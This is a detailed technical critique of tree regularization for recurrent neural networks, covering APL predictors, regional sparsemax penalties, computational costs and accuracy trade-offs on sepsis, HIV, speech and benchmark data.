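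A hundred points in a space of 41,400 dimensions vary along at most 99 directions, so the pairs contain no information about how APL changes along the other 41,301. This is a more serious problem than having more parameters than data points, since neural networks often generalise well despite that. Adding mixtures, even a thousand of them, cannot fix it, because a weighted average of recorded vectors stays within the same 99 directions. Each random weight vector does add a new direction, but it represents a network unlike the one in training.

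The L2 term in the predictor's loss helps by shrinking the parts of each $u_k$ that the data don't constrain, so the penalty's push should lie mostly in directions where the target network has recently moved. In effect, the penalty can push the network further along recent movements that came with smaller trees and back along those that came with larger ones. This is much weaker guidance than the true gradient of a smooth penalty would give, but it may be enough over hundreds of epochs.

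Another difficulty is that many different weight vectors describe the same network. Swapping two hidden units in a GRU, along with all their connections, changes the weight vector but not the function the network computes or its APL. A GRU with 100 units has 100! equivalent orderings, more than $10^{157}$. The predictor is not designed to give them all the same estimate, so what it learns about one ordering does not carry over to another.

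This may explain part of the trouble with restarts. A copy of the network trained from a different starting point could learn a similar function with its units in a different order, and its pair would then be misleading about the network in training. Recent weights from the same run don't have this problem, because the units keep their places between steps. A predictor that took the network's predicted probabilities on a fixed set of inputs, instead of its weights, would also avoid it, because reordering the units doesn't change the predictions.

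The 2021 paper reports that with augmentation the method works for networks with "100s of nodes", which Wu and colleagues consider enough for many real problems, including those in healthcare. The largest network in their tabular experiments has hidden layers of 128, 128, 128, 64 and 64 units, or about 47,000 weights with 14 inputs. Using the method on much larger networks would take a lot of computation, because the number of weights in a GRU grows roughly with the square of its units. A sepsis GRU with 1,000 units would have about 3.1 million weights, and its predictor would have nearly 78 million.

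Wang and colleagues give their GRU's size as 126,452 weights and use a predictor with hidden layers of 1,000 and 25 units, so the predictor's first layer has about 126 million weights, a thousand times as many as the GRU. A standard two-layer GRU with the 515 inputs and 200 units they describe would have about 671,000 weights, so one of these numbers may be wrong. They name overfitting as the main danger, which is reasonable because the predictor starts with 20 pairs. To counter it, they make copies of the network with noise added to each weight. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, but PyTorch, the library they used, starts the weights of a 200-unit GRU between −0.07 and 0.07 by default, so early in training the copies may consist more of noise than of the network.

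### Running costs

Wu and colleagues say that tree regularization takes less than twice as long as an L2 penalty. On the speech data, an epoch took 3,977 seconds with the tree penalty and 2,116 without it, on a single desktop processor. The longer time includes refitting the predictor, which they do only once every 25 epochs. They spread the extra 1,861 seconds over those 25 epochs and get an average of 2,191 seconds per epoch, about 4% more than without the penalty.

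The sepsis timings do not fit the headline claim. An epoch took 2,015 seconds with the tree penalty and 822 without it, nearly two and a half times as long, though the ratio would be lower if the refitting time were spread out in the same way. All of these timings are for GRUs with 10 hidden units. The sepsis GRU has 1,440 weights, compared with 41,400 in the network whose trees appear in the papers, and its predictor is correspondingly small.

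The low average depends on refitting rarely, but the reported interval is 25 epochs in the 2017 paper and 25 steps in the 2021 paper. With 3,697 training sequences in batches of 256, an epoch of the speech data has 15 steps. Refitting every 25 steps would raise the average to about 3,200 seconds per epoch, an overhead of around 50%. Refitting every 25 epochs adds little time, but the sepsis network would then take about 700 steps between refits, using a predictor fitted to an earlier state of the network.

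The papers also report that fitting a tree to 1,000 examples with 10 features takes 15.3 microseconds. Just sorting the ten columns of 1,000 numbers would take longer on ordinary hardware, so the correct unit is probably milliseconds.

Wu and colleagues later timed an epoch of ordinary training and a refit separately on the critical care data. A refit consists of drawing 1,000 mixtures, measuring their APLs and training the predictor for 100 epochs. The regional penalty in these timings has five predictors. The last two columns of the table below combine these times for two refitting schedules.

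| Penalty | Epoch of training (s) | One refit (s) | Average, refit every epoch (s) | Average, refit every 25 epochs (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 2.39 | none | 2.39 | 2.39 |
| Global tree | 5.90 | 21.42 | 27.32 | 6.76 |
| Regional tree | 6.60 | 39.88 | 46.48 | 8.20 |

The global penalty takes about 3 to 11 times as long as L2, and the regional penalty about 3 to 19 times, depending on the schedule. Wu and colleagues recommend frequent refits for the regional penalty, for example every 50 steps, so the low end of its range is probably unrealistic. Even so, they describe the method as "not computationally expensive", which is fair for a small medical model that trains in minutes. They also point out that measuring APLs in parallel with training, or refitting only some of the regional predictors each time, could make the method faster.

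### Alternatives to a predictor

Wu and colleagues tried Nelder–Mead, an optimization method that doesn't need a gradient. It keeps a set of candidate solutions and repeatedly replaces the worst one. They also tried estimating the gradient from small perturbations. Both methods either were "unreasonably expensive" or got stuck in poor solutions that depended on the starting point.

The sepsis GRU has 41,400 weights. Nelder–Mead needs one more candidate than there are weights, so it would have to measure APL for 41,401 networks before its first step. Perturbing the weights one at a time would take 41,400 measurements for a single gradient, and most of the gradient's entries would be exactly zero because no answer on the reference set would change. Training the predictor takes one measurement per step, plus the augmentation, and it can reuse old measurements until they leave the window.

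A score-function gradient gets around the flat steps by adding random noise to the weights. If $z$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise, the average APL over many noisy copies of the network is a smooth function of $W$, with gradient

$$\nabla_W\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Omega(W+\sigma z)\big]=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Omega(W+\sigma z)\,z\big].$$

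The right-hand side needs only APLs, with no derivative of the tree. Averaging over random draws gives an unbiased estimate, unlike the predictor's gradient, but a very noisy one. If the smoothed APL is close to linear locally and a baseline is subtracted, the squared error after $m$ draws is about $d/m$ times the squared length of the gradient, where $d$ is the number of weights. For the sepsis GRU, one estimate would need about 41,000 trees to bring the error down to the length of the gradient. Training might manage with fewer because gradient descent can tolerate noisy steps, but the predictor has the great advantage of reusing information from earlier trees.

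One could also randomize the answers, drawing each yes or no with the network's predicted probability instead of applying a cut-off of 0.5. The expected APL would then vary smoothly with the weights, and a patient's predicted risk would affect it even when that risk was far from 50%. The drawback is that the tree would be trained on noisy answers. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, one in five would get a yes purely by chance, and CART would add branches to fit this noise unless the minimum leaf size prevented it.

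A differentiable tree uses soft questions, each of which sends, say, 70% of an input one way and 30% the other. These proportions change smoothly with the input and the threshold, so the share of inputs that reaches each question also changes smoothly, as does APL, which is the sum of those shares. But every input now follows every path to some degree, so no one could work through the tree by hand. Turning the soft questions back into hard ones changes some of the tree's answers. Choosing which questions the tree contains remains discrete, unless the method fixes the tree's shape in advance.

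Gradients can also improve a hard tree directly. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies For Reinforcement Learning* presents DTPO, an algorithm for problems in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. DTPO optimizes a complete decision tree with policy gradients, a form of score-function gradient, using standard heuristics for fitting regression trees. It does not need an APL predictor because there is no neural network to regularize.

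## What changes when each region gets its own tree?

A tree small enough to read may be unable to imitate a good network on every kind of input, so Wu and colleagues proposed fitting a separate proxy tree in each region. They still train a single network, and the main version of the regional penalty depends only on the largest of these trees.

### Why one tree may not be enough

Wu and colleagues point out that the global APL, an average over all inputs, can stay low when most inputs have short paths, even if the tree is complicated for a minority. Training can also lower the APL by making the network give everyone in a group the same answer. If that group is the sickest patients, the network would be of little use to a doctor, even if its tree were easy to read.

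A global tree puts small groups at a particular disadvantage. Suppose one patient in ten belongs to a group with its own rule. The tree has to identify these patients before it can apply the rule. If it does so at the root, the extra question adds 1 to the APL, because every patient goes through it. The network can avoid this increase by treating the group like everyone else. The regional penalty doesn't count the question, since it takes each patient's region as given.

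The regions must be fixed before training, and every input belongs to exactly one. For intensive care patients, Wu and colleagues tried two divisions that physicians had suggested. One uses the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which measures how badly a patient's organs are failing, and separates patients within one standard deviation of the mean from those below and those above that range. The other uses the care unit: medical, surgical, trauma surgical, cardiac surgical or cardiac non-surgical. HIV patients fall into four groups by their immune cell count at the start of treatment, with borders at 200, 300 and 500 cells per cubic millimetre. For four public data sets, they used k-means, an algorithm that sorts inputs into $k$ clusters by their distance to the nearest cluster centre, with $k=5$.

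The groups can differ greatly in size. The published trees for patients with low SOFA scores cover 8,676 patient-hours, and those for high scores cover 11,903. If these hours come from the same 100,852 patient-hours as the global sepsis trees, the middle group has about 80% of the data, and the low-severity group has less than 9% of the weight in a global APL.

Regional trees also differ from explanations of single predictions, which are often made by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour very close to one input. Wu and colleagues object that users can't tell which other inputs such an explanation covers, so they may wrongly apply one patient's explanation to a similar patient. A region has an explicit border, so a doctor knows which patients its tree covers.

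In a two-dimensional example, the true boundary changes at $x=0.4$. With one tree for the whole space, the network learned a boundary that was too simple. With regions as small as possible, the rule varied erratically from one point to the next. With two regions that met at $x=0.4$, the network recovered the true boundary.

In the preprint, Wu and colleagues describe global and single-point explanations as the two extremes of the regional method, with one region for the whole data set or one for each input. At the second extreme, the penalty has no effect, because a tree for a single input needs no questions and every regional APL is zero whatever the network does. That may be why the boundary in the example with tiny regions looked so erratic.

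### Sum, maximum or sparsemax

Each region $r$ has its own APL, $\Omega_r$. Training must combine the values from all $R$ regions into one penalty.

The simplest choice is to sum the regions' APLs. Wu and colleagues call this equivalent to penalising a global tree that first branches by region, but that holds only if every region has the same number of inputs. A global APL weights each region by its number of inputs, whereas the sum weights all regions equally and so already protects small regions more than the global penalty does.

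The sum's weakness is that it keeps penalizing regions that are already simple. Replacing a one-question tree with a constant answer lowers the sum by 1, as much as cutting another region's APL from nine to eight. Wu and colleagues tried the sum on a toy problem with a simple boundary on the left and a complicated one on the right. In runs from two different starting points, one of the regions ended up with the same answer everywhere.

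The maximum, $\max_r\Omega_r$, avoids this by penalising only the region with the highest APL. The papers call it an "L0 norm", but the largest entry is conventionally the L-infinity norm, and the L0 norm counts the nonzero entries. For APLs of 6.0, 5.5 and 3.0, the L0 norm is 3, the L1 norm (the sum) is 14.5 and the L-infinity norm is 6.0. The papers also use "L0" for the sparsemax version below.

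Training with the maximum works badly. All the regions share one set of weights, so a step that simplifies the worst region can complicate another. APLs of 6.0 and 5.5 might become 5.4 and 5.9, and the next step would then simplify the second region and undo some of the progress in the first. Wu and colleagues found that training was slow and tended to get stuck in these "oscillatory minima". Differentiating the maximum is a minor problem, though they describe it as hard, because the maximum has an ordinary gradient except at ties and many image networks use it in every pooling layer.

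Their solution is sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo introduced in 2016. It turns the APLs into weights that add up to one, and gives the simpler regions a weight of exactly zero:

$$p_r=\max(\Omega_r-\tau,\,0),\qquad\text{with }\tau\text{ chosen so that }\sum_r p_r=1.$$

The penalty is then the weighted sum $\sum_r p_r\Omega_r$. For regions with APLs of 6.0, 5.5 and 3.0, lowering the threshold $\tau$ from the largest APL until the amounts above it total one gives $\tau=5.25$. The first region is 0.75 above the threshold, the second is 0.25 above it, and the third is below it, so their weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The penalty is $0.75\times6.0+0.25\times5.5=5.875$.

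The table compares these weights with those of the other methods. It includes softmax, the usual smooth approximation to the maximum, which makes each weight proportional to $e^{\Omega_r}$.

| Method | Weight at APL 6.0 | Weight at APL 5.5 | Weight at APL 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Sparsemax | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

Softmax never gives a region zero weight. Wu and colleagues report that it flattened easy regions, as the sum did, and that only sparsemax avoided this.

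Sparsemax puts all the weight on the region with the highest APL, as the maximum does, unless another region's APL is less than 1 below it. If only two regions get weight and their APLs differ by $d$, the weights are $(1+d)/2$ and $(1-d)/2$. An illustration in the journal paper gives two regions weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which means their APLs differ by 0.2.

The units of APL therefore matter. In the intensive care experiments, each region's APL is a sum over five outcomes, so a region can lead by one in total while averaging only a fifth of a question more per outcome. Sparsemax may have behaved like the plain maximum for much of that training. Dividing all the APLs by a constant greater than one before applying sparsemax would spread the weight over more regions.

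The weighted sum can also fall as a region's tree grows. Suppose the worst region's APL stays at 6.0 while the second region's rises. The penalty is 6.0 when the second APL is 5.0, falls to 5.875 when it is 5.5, and returns to 6.0 when it is 6.0. If training differentiates through the weights, it will slightly reward the network for complicating the second region between 5.0 and 5.5. Wu and colleagues cite published formulas for sparsemax's derivatives, which suggests that their training does differentiate through the weights. With two regions, the effect is never larger than 0.125, and treating the weights as constants during each step would remove it.

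Every one of these combinations still needs an APL predictor for each region.

### The five-rectangles test

Wu and colleagues compared the penalties on a synthetic problem with two input variables. Five rectangles, each 1 wide and 0.5 high, stand side by side from $x=0$ to $x=5$. The first three are centred at $y=0.4$ and the last two at $y=0.6$. Each rectangle's stretch of the x-axis was one region. They trained the network to predict which points lie inside the rectangles, using only 250 training points, 5% of them with flipped labels, and tested it on a dense set of points without noise.

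| Penalty | Test accuracy | Mean regional APL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.830 | 17.9 |
| L2 | 0.855 | 16.1 |
| Global tree | 0.845 | 6.3 |
| Regional, sum | 0.917 | 10.1 |
| Regional, sparsemax | 0.931 | 8.2 |

Sparsemax has an error of 6.9%, compared with 15.5% for the global penalty, although its trees are somewhat larger. Wu and colleagues write that a stronger global penalty made the network jump from a complicated boundary to a single straight line, with no useful boundary in between. A slightly stronger L2 penalty made the network give the same answer everywhere.

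The test favors the regional methods because its regions match the true structure exactly. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the divisions give the network prior information, which should improve its performance. Real regions will rarely fit this well, so a test with misplaced borders would have been informative.

One small tree can also describe the whole pattern. The first three rectangles have the same height and position, so the only border that matters is at $x=3$. The tree needs one question about $x$ and two about $y$ on each side, five in total, while five separate trees need two questions each, or ten. The global penalty therefore failed because training didn't find the small tree. According to a footnote in the preprint, very careful tuning might have let the global penalty find the true structure, but this is hard to do consistently.

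The comparison between sum and sparsemax is less secure. Both results use a single penalty strength, $\lambda=0.1$, which has a different effect in each method because the sum adds up five APLs while sparsemax averages a few of the largest. The sum also directly penalizes the mean APL in the last column, which is the sum divided by five, so it should normally do better on that measure. Its higher APL suggests that training found a poor solution. Results over many values of $\lambda$ and several runs would show whether sparsemax is reliably better.

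### Four public data sets

Wu and colleagues next used four data sets from the UC Irvine repository, a standard collection for testing machine learning methods. They trained each network three times at each of 20 penalty strengths between 0.0001 and 10, and plotted accuracy against the mean regional APL. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the network finds. The score is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that makes no correct positive predictions.

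| Data set | What the network predicts | Examples | APLs at which regional beats global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | whether a customer subscribes after a marketing campaign | 45,211 | 3–6 |
| Gamma | whether a telescope signal comes from a gamma ray | 19,020 | 4–7 |
| Adult | whether a person earns over $50,000 a year | 48,842 | 5–8 |
| Wine | whether a wine has a quality score of at least 5 | 4,898 | 3–4 |

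The regional penalty also produced the highest F1 score overall on all four. The global penalty and L2 produced few networks with low APLs, and F1 scores fell quickly as either penalty grew. At high penalty strengths, the regional networks performed about as well as standalone trees fitted in each region.

Wu and colleagues measured APL by fitting a separate tree in each region for every network, including those trained with a global penalty or with L2. This matters a great deal to the comparison, because only the regional methods train for this measure. They scored APL this way because a path through a global tree is often longer than it needs to be for inputs in one region. That makes sense if the reader will use regional trees. A reader who wants one tree for everything would need a comparison in which a single tree imitates each network. The regional networks might well do worse on that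 comparison, since training never rewarded them for using similar rules in different regions.

Some of the absolute scores are also poor. F1 scores on the Bank plot range from 0.04 to 0.20. About 11.7% of the Bank customers subscribed, so a model that answered yes for everyone would score 0.21, and its tree would have no questions. Scores on the Wine plot range from 0.60 to 0.80. About 96% of these wines are rated at least 5, so calling all of them good would score 0.98. (If the cut-off was really 6, it would score 0.80.) On these two data sets, an advantage over the global penalty doesn't show that the network learned anything useful. Wu and colleagues also deliberately preserved overfitting by training for 500 epochs without early stopping, the usual practice of halting when validation error starts to rise. This makes the unregularized network an easy baseline to beat.

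The same experiments also tested a global penalty on the number of nodes in the tree, the measure Wu and colleagues had rejected in favour of APL. It did worse than both APL penalties, jumping from large, accurate trees to small, inaccurate ones. One of their explanations is that node count varies more than APL during training, which makes it harder for a predictor to learn. This is a practical reason to prefer APL, but the plots again measure simplicity by APL, which a node-count penalty doesn't directly reduce.

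### Intensive care and HIV

For intensive care patients, the network predicted treatments such as vasopressors, sedation, mechanical ventilation and renal replacement therapy (dialysis, for example). Wu and colleagues report that, for every outcome they plotted and both ways of dividing the patients, sparsemax gave much higher AUC than the other methods over some range of APLs. The global penalty often had little effect. With SOFA regions, networks trained with it for vasopressors and ventilation stayed close to the unregularized ones. With care units as regions, some of its networks for sedation and ventilation had both low AUC and high APL.

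This is surprising, because earlier in the paper the global penalty finds small, accurate trees for sepsis patients. But the set-up has also changed. The first experiments used GRUs, whereas a later plot labels the intensive care networks as ordinary feedforward ones. Some of the outcomes are different, and the score is now regional APL. Without a comparison that changes one of these at a time, it isn't clear how much of the global penalty's failure comes from having only one tree.

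The published ventilation trees show why a doctor might want separate ones. For patients with high SOFA scores, the tree has a single question, about the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness from 3 to 15. It predicts ventilation at 12 or below, and this matches the network on all 11,903 patient-hours. For patients with low SOFA scores, the tree has three questions, and none is about consciousness. It predicts no ventilation if the patient's air supply is less than about 40% oxygen or their blood oxygen saturation is below about 98%. The last question separates patients on 40% oxygen from those on more. The tree's APL is 1.69.

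For HIV patients, Wu and colleagues again report that the regional penalty gave more accurate predictions and simpler trees. But a simple tree for the onset of AIDS would be of little use, because the network it explains barely predicts that outcome. Every AUC in that plot lies between about 0.55 and 0.59, close to chance.

They print mortality trees for three of the four HIV groups, with the captions "High Mortality", "Mid Mortality" and "Low Mortality". "High", "Mid" and "Low" probably refer to the patients' immunity, since the network predicts death for 18% of the records in the "high" tree and 56% in the "low" one. This fits the text, which says that patients with weaker immune systems have a higher risk of dying.

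The counts in these trees are hard to believe. The "high" and "mid" trees each cover exactly 71,289 records, although no patient should be in both groups. Both also contain a leaf with 3,574 noes and 792 yeses, reached through different questions. This is most likely a copying error. All ten leaves of the "mid" tree also have more noes than yeses, so the tree predicts "no" however its nine questions are answered. Pruning should have reduced it to a single leaf.

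The path lengths don't match the plots either. The three trees have APLs of 3.1, 3.2 and 3.4, and no path has more than five questions, but the APLs in the mortality plot run from 10 to 22. The trees' average leaf labels are closer, at 7.1, 9.1 and 10.4. Averaging leaf labels instead of path lengths seems to have inflated the global results, and the same mistake may affect the regional ones. If so, the APLs in this section's tables are also rough complexity scores rather than numbers of questions.

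### Choosing regions, crossing borders and reading every tree

The regional penalty protects only the groups that someone defined as regions. Suppose the regions are three levels of severity, and patients with kidney disease make up a small share of each. Training can still lower every regional APL by producing a network that doesn't capture what is special about kidney disease, which is the same problem the global penalty had, now inside each region. Making kidney disease its own region would help, but someone would have to know in advance that it mattered.

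Neighbouring trees can also disagree at the border between their regions. HIV patients with immune cell counts of 299 and 301, for example, have different trees. The network has no built-in jump at that border, since the same weights apply on both sides, but CART fits each tree separately and the penalty doesn't require neighbouring trees to agree. A sudden change of answer may therefore come from the trees rather than the network. In the ventilation example, the low-severity tree predicts no and the high-severity tree predicts yes for a patient with a coma score of 10 who breathes 30% oxygen. The tree that applies to a patient can also change during a hospital stay as their SOFA score changes.

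With k-means regions, a person has to compare the input with five cluster centres to find the right tree. For the Bank data, which has 17 features, that means squaring and adding up at least 85 differences, far more arithmetic than following a tree with an APL of 5. Regional APL doesn't include this work. Hand-made regions fit the goal of a simulatable model much better than automatic clusters do, because a nurse can look up a care unit or a SOFA score.

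The number of trees also grows quickly, because each outcome needs a tree in each region. Five intensive care outcomes require 15 trees with three SOFA groups and 25 with five care units. The HIV network predicts 15 outcomes for four groups, so it needs 60 trees. The three published HIV trees have 26 questions in total, so the full set would have about 520 if the average size stayed the same. An intensivist who reviewed nine of the intensive care trees suggested dividing patients by ventilation status as well as SOFA score, which would double the number of regions.

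Giving each region its own tree doesn't lengthen the path for a single patient, who needs only one tree per outcome. But someone checking the whole model for dangerous rules has to read every tree, including any logic that several regions share. Penalizing the maximum or sparsemax does little to help this reader, because while the worst region has an APL of 6, neither penalty pushes a region at 4 down to 2. Penalizing the sum does, but it risks reducing that region's tree to a single leaf.

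## How much accuracy does a smaller tree cost?

On the sepsis data, for which Wu and colleagues published their fullest results, a mild tree penalty reduces a network's accuracy little or not at all, and a strong one reduces it a lot. An ordinary GRU with fewer units is often as accurate as a mildly penalized network and has an equally small proxy tree, so most of the mild penalty's benefit is available without it.

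### Reading an accuracy-against-APL curve

Wu and colleagues train the same network many times with different values of $\lambda$ and plot each result as a point. The horizontal axis is the APL of the network's proxy tree, and the vertical axis is the network's AUC on test data. Good results are at the top left, where the network is accurate and its tree is small. An unpenalized network is usually towards the right. A very strong penalty moves the network to the bottom left, where its AUC is near 0.5.

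At any given APL, the vertical gap between the tree-penalty curve and the L1 or L2 curve is the accuracy gained by choosing the tree penalty instead. The drop from the unpenalized network is the accuracy lost by using a penalty at all. Both papers claim simpler models "without sacrificing predictive power", but most of the evidence compares the tree penalty with L1 and L2. A network trained with the tree penalty can be more accurate than the L1 and L2 networks at every APL and still be much less accurate than the unpenalized network.

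The two axes also describe different models, since the AUC is measured on the network and the APL on the tree. Someone who uses only the tree gets the tree's accuracy, which can be much lower than the network's.

The signal-and-noise task is a good example because Wu and colleagues published the probabilities used to generate its data. The label is positive when a hidden process is in its first state and feature 0 is on. The strongly penalized network yields a tree with three splits, which predicts positive if features 0 and 3 are on and feature 4 is off. Wu and colleagues describe this tree as recovering the true process. But in the first state, feature 3 is on only half the time, so the tree misses half of the positive cases. It also predicts positive for some inputs from the second state. In the long run, about 77% of its positive predictions would be correct, and its AUC would be about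 0.74. A GRU can do better because earlier time steps contain information about the current state.

The APLs below are the published ones, so they are rough complexity scores.

### Gains over L1 and L2

The three real data sets are much larger than the synthetic one:

- The sepsis data cover 11,786 intensive care patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. Each hour has 35 vital signs and lab results, and the average stay in the data is 15 hours.
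- The HIV data cover 53,236 patients from EuResist, a European treatment database. Each time step is an interval of four to six months with 40 features. The 15 outcomes include death, poor adherence to treatment and a dangerously low count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV attacks.
- The speech data are 6,303 recorded sentences from TIMIT, a collection of recordings by 630 American English speakers. At each moment the network decides whether the speaker is producing a stop, a consonant such as "b" or "g" that blocks the flow of air.

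Wu and colleagues summarize the gains as ranges read from their curves.

| Task | APL of one tree | Gain in AUC over L1 and L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 2–10 | 0.05–0.1 |
| HIV: low CD4 count | 10–15 | 0.03–0.15 |
| HIV: poor adherence | 19–25 | 0.03–0.05 |
| Speech | 20–30 | 0.05–0.1 |

On signal-and-noise, the tree penalty reaches an AUC of about 0.9 with an APL of 10, while L1 and L2 need an APL of more than 25 to reach the same AUC. The elastic net, which adds the L1 and L2 penalties together, showed no visible difference from using either alone. For HIV adherence, every method did badly at APLs below 19.

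A gain of 0.1 is large, so the tree penalty is a much better choice than L1 or L2 for someone who has already decided to use a network of this size and needs a small tree. We can't tell from the ranges how much accuracy each of these networks lost compared with having no penalty.

### Sepsis: what the penalty costs

The appendix to the 2017 paper lists the AUC for each sepsis outcome and the total APL of the five trees. The table below gives some of these results for four outcomes. It omits the fifth, median vasopressor dose, which is almost identical to the maximum dose.

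| Model | $\lambda$ | Total APL | Hospital mortality | 90-day mortality | Ventilation | Maximum vasopressor dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, 100 units | none | 94.2 | 0.733 | 0.727 | 0.878 | 0.798 |
| GRU, 100 units | 70 | 61.0 | 0.736 | 0.738 | 0.881 | 0.799 |
| GRU, 15 units | none | 61.0 | 0.753 | 0.745 | 0.891 | 0.802 |
| GRU, 100 units | 2,000 | 48.2 | 0.723 | 0.717 | 0.834 | 0.762 |
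| GRU, 5 units | none | 45.4 | 0.736 | 0.730 | 0.880 | 0.786 |
| Logistic regression | none | 32.5 | 0.698 | 0.699 | 0.824 | 0.739 |
| GRU, 100 units | 5,000 | 26.1 | 0.655 | 0.655 | 0.675 | 0.653 |
| GRU, 100 units | 8,000 | 13.4 | 0.530 | 0.524 | 0.503 | 0.506 |

For the 100-unit GRU, a penalty strength of 70 cuts the total APL by about a third without reducing accuracy. At 2,000, the APL is about half its original value. The two mortality predictions are still nearly as good as before, but the ventilation AUC has fallen by 0.044. At 5,000, the ventilation AUC is down to 0.675, which means the network ranks a ventilated patient-hour above an unventilated one about two times in three, compared with about seven times in eight without the penalty. At 8,000, the network's predictions are no better than chance.

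The slight improvement at $\lambda=70$ is probably noise. Raising $\lambda$ from 20 to 70 increased all five AUCs, by 0.008 to 0.029, and there is no obvious reason why a stronger penalty should help so consistently. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between single runs are therefore weak evidence of a real effect.

### A smaller network instead

The 15-unit GRU has the same total APL as the 100-unit GRU trained with $\lambda=70$, and a higher AUC on all five outcomes. The 5-unit GRU has a lower APL than the 100-unit GRU trained with $\lambda=2{,}000$, and also has a higher AUC on all five outcomes, by 0.046 for ventilation. It has 645 weights instead of 41,400 and doesn't need an APL predictor.

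Some of these gaps are within the noise, but the overall pattern isn't. For both mortality outcomes and for ventilation, each of the seven plain GRUs with 10 to 50 units beats every 100-unit GRU in the table, with or without a penalty. The 100-unit network was too big for these data. A mild tree penalty removes some of its unneeded complexity, and choosing a smaller network does the same with less computation. Wu and colleagues write that larger models with regularization "tended to perform the best", but that isn't true of the sepsis GRUs.

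None of this contradicts the published curves, because every network on the sepsis curves has 100 units. The curves also show one outcome at a time, whereas the table adds up five. An APL of 2 to 10 per outcome corresponds to a total of roughly 10 to 50, which requires penalty strengths of about 2,000 and above. So the gains of 0.05 to 0.1 over L1 and L2 come from the range in which the tree penalty also reduces accuracy substantially, but less than L1 and L2 do.

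The 5-unit GRU averages 9.1 per outcome, just inside that range. The only plain GRU in the table with a lower APL has a single unit and is useless for predicting ventilation, with an AUC of 0.476. Logistic regression does far better, with an AUC of 0.824 for ventilation at a total APL of 32.5. It predicts each outcome from a weighted sum of the 35 measurements. The penalized GRU with a total APL of 26.1 has a somewhat smaller tree, but its AUC is 0.15 lower. A person can work out a weighted sum of 35 numbers by hand, though it is tedious, and get exactly the model's answer.

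A small GRU trained with a tree penalty might keep the 5-unit network's accuracy at a much lower APL, but Wu and colleagues did not report that comparison. They trained 10-unit GRUs with the penalty to measure running times, and published only the times.

### Speech, HIV and the synthetic task

The speech results are less favourable to mild penalties and more favourable to strong ones.

| Model | $\lambda$ | APL | AUC |
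|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, 75 units | none | 69.0 | 0.962 |
| GRU, 75 units | 0.5 | 60.9 | 0.937 |
| GRU, 10 units | none | 60.1 | 0.951 |
| GRU, 5 units | none | 49.3 | 0.945 |
| GRU, 75 units | 10 | 46.7 | 0.929 |
| GRU, 1 unit | none | 42.6 | 0.917 |
| GRU, 75 units | 500 | 28.4 | 0.900 |
| GRU, 75 units | 800 | 22.7 | 0.747 |

Here the largest plain GRU is the most accurate, so the penalty has no surplus complexity to remove and the AUC starts to fall immediately. Down to an APL of about 50, a smaller network is again the better choice. The penalty's advantage is at lower APLs, where the penalized network reaches 28.4 with an AUC of 0.900, while no plain GRU in the table gets below 42.6. Raising $\lambda$ from 700 to 800 lowers the APL by only 2.5 but reduces the AUC from 0.863 to 0.747.

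Even the good result may leave a tree too large for a person to follow. Wu and colleagues say that a person might manage a tree with an APL of up to 10, but that anything over 20 would be extremely hard to follow, if it is possible at all. They concede that on the speech data they could only reduce the APL from about 60 to 30 before losing too much accuracy, and that a tree with an APL of 30 is still not interpretable. Even a short tree would mean little to most people, because its inputs are 26 numbers that summarize the sound's frequency spectrum and how it is changing.

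On the HIV data, it is hard to tell how much accuracy is lost to the penalty because the unpenalized network is a strange baseline. The 100-unit GRU has a total APL of 67.2 without a penalty and 91.0 at $\lambda=0.01$. A penalty that weak should change almost nothing, and on the sepsis data it changed very little. Either HIV runs vary enormously or something else differed between these two runs. The total falls clearly below the unpenalized value only at $\lambda=300$, where it is 54.1. At that setting, the AUC for low CD4 counts is 0.028 higher than without a penalty, the AUCs for mortality and adherence are slightly lower, and the AUC for treatment success is 0.049 lower.

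The comparison with smaller networks is mixed too. A plain 75-unit GRU has a lower APL than the 100-unit GRU at $\lambda=70$ and does better on three of the four outcomes in the table. A 25-unit GRU, with an APL of 60.1, does better on two outcomes and worse on two than the penalized network with an APL of 54.1. The 5-unit GRU, which did very well on sepsis, does poorly on nearly every outcome here, and its trees are not usefully smaller than the 25-unit network's.

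Strong penalties also affect the HIV outcomes unevenly. At $\lambda=8{,}000$, the AUC is 0.741 for mortality but 0.500 for low CD4 counts and 0.503 for treatment success. The penalty applies to the total across outcomes, so training can lower it by sacrificing accuracy on some outcomes and keeping the questions that help most with others. A hospital that cared about treatment success would need to check that outcome separately, since the average across outcomes could look acceptable even when predictions of treatment success are poor.

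On the synthetic task, the penalty helps a network that is too large. At $\lambda=7{,}000$, it raises a 20-unit GRU's AUC from 0.934 to 0.944 and lowers its APL from 37.1 to 22.5. A plain 5-unit GRU has an AUC of 0.948 and an APL of 26.3, almost the same as the 20-unit GRU at $\lambda=200$. When the penalty brings the 20-unit GRU's APL down to 9.1, its AUC is about 0.03 lower than without the penalty, and at an APL of 3.4 it is more than 0.1 lower.

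### Letting a GRU correct a simpler model

Wu and colleagues also tried to reduce what the network has to learn by combining a GRU with a hidden Markov model (HMM). An HMM assumes that a patient is in one of a fixed number of unobserved states, moves between them with fixed probabilities, and has measurements that depend on the current state. From the measurements so far, it calculates how likely each state is and uses those probabilities to predict the outcome. In the hybrid, the GRU learns to correct the HMM's errors. Training fits both models at the same time, and the tree penalty applies only to the GRU's output.

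For ventilation, the hybrid reaches an AUC of 0.88 with an APL of 28, while the penalized GRU alone reaches the same AUC with an APL of 60. These APLs are totals over five outcomes, so the averages per tree are about 6 and 12. The best simple alternative, a plain 5-unit GRU, also reaches 0.88 with an APL of 45, so the hybrid's advantage over it is smaller than over the penalized GRU.

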